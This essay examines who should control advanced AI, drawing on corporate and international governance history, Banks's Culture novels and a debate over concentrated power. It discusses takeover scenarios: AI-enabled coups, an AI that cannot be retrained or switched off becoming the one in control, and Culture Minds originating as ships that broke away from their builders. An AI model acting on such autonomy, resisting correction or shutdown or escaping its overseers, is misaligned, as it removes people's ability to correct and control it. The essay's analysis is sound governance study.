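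The main objection is that shares may bring investors money without much control. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta while owning a much smaller part of its stock, because some of his shares carry extra votes. Brazil could not outvote him by buying a billion dollars' worth of Meta stock. People too poor to buy shares would have even less influence, though AI might affect them just as much. Foreign owners would also depend on the host government to respect their rights after AGI had made that government far more powerful.

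Governments that own shares don't always get control either. In August 2025, the American government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel but agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the directors on most matters. It has more control over U.S. Steel through a single "golden share" it received in June 2025, which allows the president to veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters.

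A public wealth fund could buy shares in AI companies for all citizens. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, publishes how it votes and refuses to invest in some companies for ethical reasons. Its managers answer to public authorities, which gives Norwegian voters some influence over them. But with 1.5% of the votes, the fund can rarely change a decision that most other shareholders support. Alaska has used its oil fund to pay residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but the dividend gives them no say in where companies drill. A fund that owned most of an AI company could choose its directors, and a minister who could appoint the fund's managers might then control the AI.

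### One laboratory for many countries

In *Peace Through Prophecy*, the Delhi Accords merge the leading AI projects, but it is unclear who governs the merged project. Two existing governance models show how countries could divide votes and costs.

At CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, each member state has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. Members pay according to their national income, so Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget but has the same vote as Estonia. This treats countries as equals, but the United States would have little reason to give up a lead in AI for one vote among dozens. CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results and avoid military work. A project with dangerous AI would need to keep some results secret, and its members' armies would want them.

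Intelsat, which started in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave more votes to members that invested more. Comsat, the American company that represented the United States, held a share of about 61% at first and managed the system. Other countries complained, and permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any one member at 40% of the votes on the governing board and created an assembly in which each government had one vote. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

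Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, prefers Intelsat as a model. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI and is meant to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, though the author isn't confident about every part of the proposal. The United States would be more likely to join if its funding gave it votes. But Intelsat's members took nine years to replace their temporary rules with permanent ones, and with AI the early years might determine the outcome.

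Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains why. The first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, raise its own army and disarm every other country. It could then choose whether to give power back to others. The essay describes this scenario as speculative. If it is right, voting rules would matter only while the other members could still enforce them. They might keep that ability for longer by spreading the data centres across several countries, so that no single government could seize them all.

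### A company that governed

The British state once took most of a century to gain control of a company that ruled millions of people. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765, after the Company's soldiers had won two decisive battles, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company's directors in London answered to shareholders, and the people who paid the taxes had no say in choosing the directors.

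The British government had reasons not to interfere. From 1767, the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its stock. In 1769 and 1770, a famine killed at least a million people in Bengal, and by some estimates far more, while the Company continued to collect taxes. Parliament took firm action only after the Company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan.

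The Regulating Act of 1773, which came with the loan, established a governor-general in Bengal and a supreme court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about India. Ministers could now learn more but still had little power to give orders. Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave them that power through a Board of Control, which could change the directors' instructions to officials in India. The shareholders kept their dividends, and the directors still appointed most of the staff.

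Parliament also impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for corruption and misrule. His trial began in 1788 and ended in his acquittal seven years later.

The Company's charter helped Parliament more than the trial did, because it expired every 20 years or so and the Company had to defend its record each time it asked for a renewal. Parliament ended most of its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trading business in 1833. After a great rebellion in 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred its territories and army to the Crown, and the Company finally closed in 1874. Ministers gained the power to give the Company orders 19 years after it began to collect Bengal's taxes, and the state took over completely after 93 years.

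An AI company's charter doesn't expire, but a government could issue temporary licences to train or run the most powerful models, so the developer would have to return every few years and explain what it had done. Delay is the more worrying part of the comparison with the East India Company. A letter from Calcutta took months to reach London, so neither side could act quickly, whereas an AI company could change its models overnight while a parliament was still debating the previous year's events.

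The people of India also gained much less from the takeover than the British state did. They had not been able to vote for the directors, and after 1858 they could not vote for the Parliament that replaced the directors. In Grant and Keohane's terms, India's rulers now answered to those who had given them power, but not to the people their decisions affected.

### When the state needs the company's AI

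A government may find it hard to punish a company that runs its tax offices, hospitals and air defences. If a regulator suspended the company's AI after a scandal, the hospitals might stop working the same afternoon. Knowing this, the company could break the rules with little fear of suspension. The regulator could still fine the company, but the company might recover the money by charging the government higher prices.

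States already depend on companies in this way. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle that regularly carried astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and SpaceX also had a great deal to lose, but NASA had no replacement ready.

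Governments have faced a similar problem with banks. In 2008, they rescued several that had behaved recklessly, because letting them fail would have harmed everyone else. Regulators later made the largest banks write "living wills", plans for closing them without bringing down the economy. Regulators could require the same of AI companies. A company might store a copy of its weights with a trustee, and the government could keep enough machines and engineers to run essential services for a few months. Using two suppliers would also help, as long as they didn't rent from the same data centre.

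These precautions would give the government its own weights, compute and engineers. It would then depend less on the company, and less on the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part in an AI-enabled coup. A safeguard against a powerful company could therefore help a president stay in office illegally. The government could reduce this danger by giving the emergency copy to several bodies and requiring a court's permission to use it, but this might keep it from acting quickly in an emergency.

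In an earlier example, parliament sacked a minister for tampering with the health ministry's AI. To do this, parliament must have had records that the minister couldn't alter and engineers who understood the system. The minister must also have been unable to use the AI to blackmail members of parliament before they voted. And after the vote, the guards at the data centre must have obeyed parliament rather than him.

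## Does it matter who is in control if the AI is safe and goods are plentiful?

A hopeful author could accept that a few people will control advanced AI without restraint from any parliament, and still see no reason to say who they are. If the AI is safe and goods are plentiful, a woman with chest pain gets a surgeon whoever is in control. Most people today could not name the owner of the reservoir that supplies their water, and few are harmed by not knowing.

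Three separate claims could support the view that it doesn't matter who is in control. The first is that an AI with good values would serve everyone, no matter who owned it. The second is that abundance would remove the motive to dominate people. The third is that a ruler with complete security and excellent advice would become kind. Any one of these might be enough, so a critic has to answer all three.

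### Obedient AI and AI with values of its own

People may call an AI safe because it reliably does what its controller tells it, or because it reliably does what is good, whatever its controller says. If a company that runs an AI doctor orders it to recommend the company's own heart drug to patients who would do better on another, an obedient AI would recommend the drug, while one that acts on good values of its own would refuse.

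If AI is obedient, it matters more who is in control, because the AI has replaced the managers, doctors and pharmacists who might have objected to a corrupt order. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that AI loyal to leaders could also help them stage a coup.

An AI that refuses bad orders makes it matter less who owns it, but only as long as the owner can't remove the refusals. A company with the weights and enough compute can train the refusals away or go back to an earlier model that never had them. Good values make it irrelevant who controls the AI only if nobody can retrain it, replace it or switch it off against its will, and in that case the AI itself is in control. A law could forbid owners to remove certain refusals, but then it would matter who enforced the law.

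If the AI is in control, it matters who chose its values. Somebody has to decide whether an AI doctor will help a dying patient end her life, and whether it will tell a fifteen-year-old's parents that she is pregnant. Decent people disagree about both. The developer's answer would apply in every clinic on earth, and voters who disliked it could not replace the AI as they might replace a health minister.

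### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels depict a society in which AIs with their own values run almost everything. Banks thought it was a very good society, and he summed up his sympathies as "La Culture: c'est moi" in an interview that Roberts (2014) published after Banks's death. Leaders of AI companies like the Culture too. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the novels "the best picture of a post-AGI future".

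*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) gives the fullest description of how the Culture works. Thirty trillion people live there without money or private property. Machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, so nobody is exploited. People have little reason to steal because objects have only sentimental value.

Most people live on Orbitals, enormous ring-shaped habitats. Each Orbital has an AI at its centre, often a Mind, that runs or helps to run its transport and manufacturing. Every starship also has a Mind, which Banks compares to the brain in a human body, so asking who owns a ship would be like asking who owns somebody's body. The ship needs no human owner, captain or crew, and the humans aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

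Banks also explains that this began when ships and habitats broke away from the states and companies that had built them. Rebellion is easier in space because a ship that supplies its own air and food can leave, whereas a government can surround a rebellious town. An AI in a data centre on Earth couldn't leave, and it would need electricity and deliveries of new chips, so a government could seize the data centre much as it could seize a town.

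The origin of the Minds' values is harder to find. For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed other AIs, within broad limits. The designers make sure that a new AI wants to live, experience things and understand them, and that it enjoys its own thoughts. Banks doesn't include kindness to humans in this list, and argues only that AIs might well agree to further the aims of the civilisation that made them. He doesn't say who designed the first AIs, and he told Roberts that he had never worked out the conflicts in the Culture's history.

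Whether humans could refuse a decision by the Minds depends on where they live. Any citizen may call a referendum at any time, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. But a machine usually carries out the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Voting makes sense on fewer matters aboard a starship, because the ship has a mind of its own. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests ask for a detour to watch a supernova.

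Humans in the Culture can leave more easily than they can overrule a Mind. Before a major war, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral. This Peace faction still includes millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. However, a ship that leaves takes its Mind with it. Someone who leaves for another civilisation loses access to the Culture's technology, and the Culture supervises the move. So humans can refuse when some Minds agree with them, or when they are willing to give up a great deal. If every Mind opposed them, they would probably have no way to resist.

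*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), a critical blog post, calls the Minds' control "absolute" and describes the humans as closer to pets than to independent agents. The Peace faction's departure is evidence against "absolute", but weaker evidence because Minds left with the humans. Boucher and McAvan object that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, so that politics disappears.

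The Culture does not support the idea that people could have its comforts while a company stays in charge of the AI. Banks told Roberts that people who hoped to become like the Culture would have to develop AIs "and let them be themselves", which he called "another big ask". A company that took the Culture as its goal would have to plan for a time when it could no longer give its AI orders.

### What stays scarce

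The claim that plenty removes the motive to dominate has some historical support. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, points out that much of the worst cruelty made somebody richer. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Russian nobles kept their serfs partly because freeing them would have been ruinous. Herd admits that he knows about serfdom only from asking two AI models, but the general point is reasonable. A ruler whose machines could make anything would have nothing to gain by robbing people and would lose almost nothing by being generous.

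Some goods stay scarce however much machines produce. The economist Fred Hirsch called many of them "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), because their value depends on how much of them other people have. Status is the clearest example, since a medal doesn't distinguish anybody if everyone in the country receives one.

Particular places would still be scarce even if living space were plentiful. Banks calculates that the matter in one Earth could make 1,500 Orbitals, each with 20 times the Earth's surface. None of them would contain the Old City of Jerusalem, so people who wanted it would still have to share it or fight over it.

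Of the things that stay scarce when goods are plentiful, authority is the most troublesome. A country has one policy on whether its schools teach religion, and whoever sets it also decides for people who disagree. Machines can't produce more authority for everyone, because one person's authority means that other people have to go along with it. A ruler who already has every object he wants might find authority one of the few things still worth having.

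Banks evidently did not believe that plenty would end ambition. The Culture still has megalomaniacs, whom it diverts into elaborate games, some of which take up whole Orbitals. A few acquire a private starship as a status symbol. If one flies off to make himself emperor of a backward planet, the Culture's agents are free to follow and stop him. The Culture also tries to give people less power the more they want it. These precautions work because somebody stronger than the megalomaniac is watching him, so they would not restrain one who had the strongest AI.

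### Would a secure ruler become kind?

Herd also defends the claim that complete security would improve a ruler. He debated it on the forum LessWrong with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026). They report exchanging private drafts for about a month, each revising his statement about ten times to answer the other's. They still disagreed when they published. Their statements concern AI that obeys whoever controls it, though both writers would prefer AI that acted on good values, or no such powerful AI at all.

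According to cousin_it, people have usually suffered more under rulers whose power over them was more absolute. His best example is Leopold, who treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. Leopold's character can't explain the difference, since he ruled both. People may not be any safer under a ruler whose superintelligent AI makes their labour unnecessary. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans and took their land.

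Even if the ruler were rich enough to easily spare something for everyone, he might prefer to spend his wealth on new creatures he had designed, or on a select few of those that already existed. If he did want to help everyone, he could impose his religion or ideology on them as part of the help.

A wise AI adviser might restrain a ruler, but cousin_it doubts that the ruler would accept one. Rulers like advisers who agree with them, and an AI that always agreed could let a ruler lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less real. If several such rulers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would probably win.

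He would therefore rather spread AI widely. Technology improves for defenders as well as attackers, so one person's AI could cure a virus that another person made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drones. He adds that India's famines stopped when British rule ended. Independent India has had serious food shortages, but no famine on the scale of Bengal's in 1943.

Herd replies that history provides little evidence about secure power, because no ruler has ever had it. Kings and dictators feared that whoever overthrew them would torture them and their families, and they had to fight rivals to keep power. Herd blames this fear and competition for most of the corruption that people attribute to power itself. He thinks that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm. In his view, someone with no rivals and nothing to fear would be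 free to act on those wishes, and would probably become a better person over the decades.

Herd argues that good advice would help, because ignorance and incompetence have killed more people under dictatorships than malice has. A Soviet party chief once promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered to meet the target that he crippled production in later years. An honest superintelligence would have warned Khrushchev. A ruler could order his AI to flatter him, but he would know that he had given the order. Herd expects that, over centuries, most rulers would listen to their critics and eventually let others live freely and well, while keeping a good deal for themselves.

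Herd fears wide distribution more. A superintelligent AI could invent new weapons or build a still more powerful AI, so he compares it to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. For distribution to be safe, defence would have to be stronger than attack for every possible weapon. Otherwise someone would have to watch everybody all the time, which would give them the concentrated power that distribution was meant to prevent.

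Herd and cousin_it also disagree about whether competition between rulers would leave enough wealth for everyone. cousin_it argues that competition can use up any amount of wealth, since a ruler who doesn't spend everything on competing will lose. Herd expects the competition to be short, and thinks that even 1% of such an enormous economy would make everyone richer than people have ever been.

Some readers questioned Herd's psychological assumptions. One thought that comfort breeds complacency, so a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never bother to improve. The same reader doubted that a three-year-old who got whatever he asked for, and matured only if he asked to, would grow into a good man. Another pointed out that people who are safe and well fed still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might try to control those opinions. Herd answered that the easiest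 way to be popular is to give people what they want, but agreed that status could remain a problem.

A commenter on Herd's longer post compared his argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that powerful people who hurt others for a small profit are bad people, and that removing the profit does not make them good. Herd replied that ordinary empathy would be enough once cruelty brought no profit.

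The historical examples cannot settle this. Leopold ruled Belgium under a constitution and the Congo as his private property, which fits cousin_it's view, but the money was in the Congo, which fits Herd's. Nobody can test what a person does after a century of perfect safety, and Herd says repeatedly that he is unsure.

Even if Herd is right, it still matters who controls the AI. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain such power, because sadists and psychopaths are rare but more common among the powerful. He considers a small group safer than one person, and would like the public to direct that group. He also recommends putting a lot of effort into the 2028 American presidential election, which would make little sense if any winner would become kind.

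### The kind master

Even if the ruler does become kind and stays that way, the philosopher Philip Pettit would still say that the ruler's subjects are unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he writes that one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person who interferes to consider the other's interests as the other sees them.

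The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master lets him live where he likes, marry whom he likes and keep his wages, and never gives him an order. But the master could sell him tomorrow. The slave has his pleasant life only because his master allows it, so he would be wise to keep his master happy.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) applies this to superintelligent AI that wishes people well. Such an AI would be like a kind owner, and "the pets of kind owners are still pets". It might ask people what they wanted and listen carefully to the answer, but for Pettit, people under someone's power are free only if they can effectively contest how it is used. Sparrow adds that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to overthrow it. His argument applies equally to a human ruler whose AI could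 defeat any uprising.

Many liberals reply that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Isaiah Berlin, who called this "negative" liberty, accepted in 1958 that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a lot of personal freedom. A citizen of the Culture can live for four centuries, change sex at will and travel between the stars. It seems odd to call her less free than a bus driver who lives in a well-run republic but can't afford a holiday.

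Sparrow suspects that negative liberty, the view that freedom is only the absence of interference, appeals to writers on friendly AI partly because powerful companies fund many of them. Even if he is right, that doesn't show the view is wrong. Pettit has a better argument against it. On that view, the slave of a harsh master could make himself freer by grovelling until the master left him alone, which seems absurd.

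Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend negative liberty, argue that the slave who grovels is less free on their view too, because he can go to the market but can't both go and be rude to his master. They also count the probability of interference, so a kind master reduces his slave's freedom to the extent that he might stop being kind.

The two views therefore agree about most real masters but disagree about a master who is certain never to interfere. Pettit would still call that master's slave unfree, and Carter and Kramer would not. Sparrow discusses an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm people, and concedes that it pushes republican intuitions to their limits. If a controller's kindness is not guaranteed, a liberal also has to ask how long it is likely to last.

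### Ten kind rulers in a row

Even a kind ruler usually has a successor. If each new controller is benign with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are benign is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A system that produces a benign controller nine times out of ten has about a 65% chance of producing at least one bad one among ten successive controllers. If each rules for 25 years, that is a span of 250 years. The chance that every controller so far has been benign drops below half at the seventh.

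The figure of 0.9 is invented, and successions are rarely independent. A kind ruler might choose a kind heir, or the power might attract people who would do anything to get it.

| Assumption | Chance that all ten are benign |
|---|---|
| Each is benign with probability 0.9 | 35% |
| Each is benign with probability 0.99 | 90% |
| The first is benign with probability 0.9, and each benign ruler has a 0.95 chance of a benign successor | 57% |
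| The first is benign with probability 0.9, and each later one with probability 0.8 | 12% |

A democracy doesn't need every leader to be good, because voters can dismiss a bad one. If nobody can dismiss the person who controls superintelligent AI, a single bad ruler might choose every ruler after him.

If the controller never dies, perhaps because AI has cured ageing, there is no successor to worry about. If his character never changed, there would be a 90% chance of permanent kindness, which is much better than 35%, but also a 10% chance of permanent cruelty. Stalin's death in 1953 led to the release of more than a million prisoners, and people under an immortal tyrant could not hope for such relief.

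His character would probably change over such a long life. If a benign ruler has a 10% chance each century of turning cruel for good, the chance that he is still benign after a thousand years is again about 35%. Herd expects rulers to change mostly for the better. If a cruel ruler has a 5% chance each decade of reforming for good, the chance that he has done so is about 40% after one century and 92% after five. This would help people born late enough to live under the reformed ruler. One of Herd's readers objected that the chance need not stay the same, since the ruler might ask his AI early on to alter his mind so that he could never reform.

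An AI that nobody can replace raises the same problem, and it could do great harm without being malicious. Herd worries that even a good ruler could make a huge moral mistake and never correct it, for example by failing to see that some AIs can suffer. If people in 1700 had built an AI with their own values and put it permanently in charge, it might still be defending slavery. In the Culture, an AI whose personality turns out badly must choose between redesign, a more limited role and a supervised exile. This is possible because there are many Minds. Core Central, the AI in charge of the world in one of the contest entries, has no equals that could make it do this.
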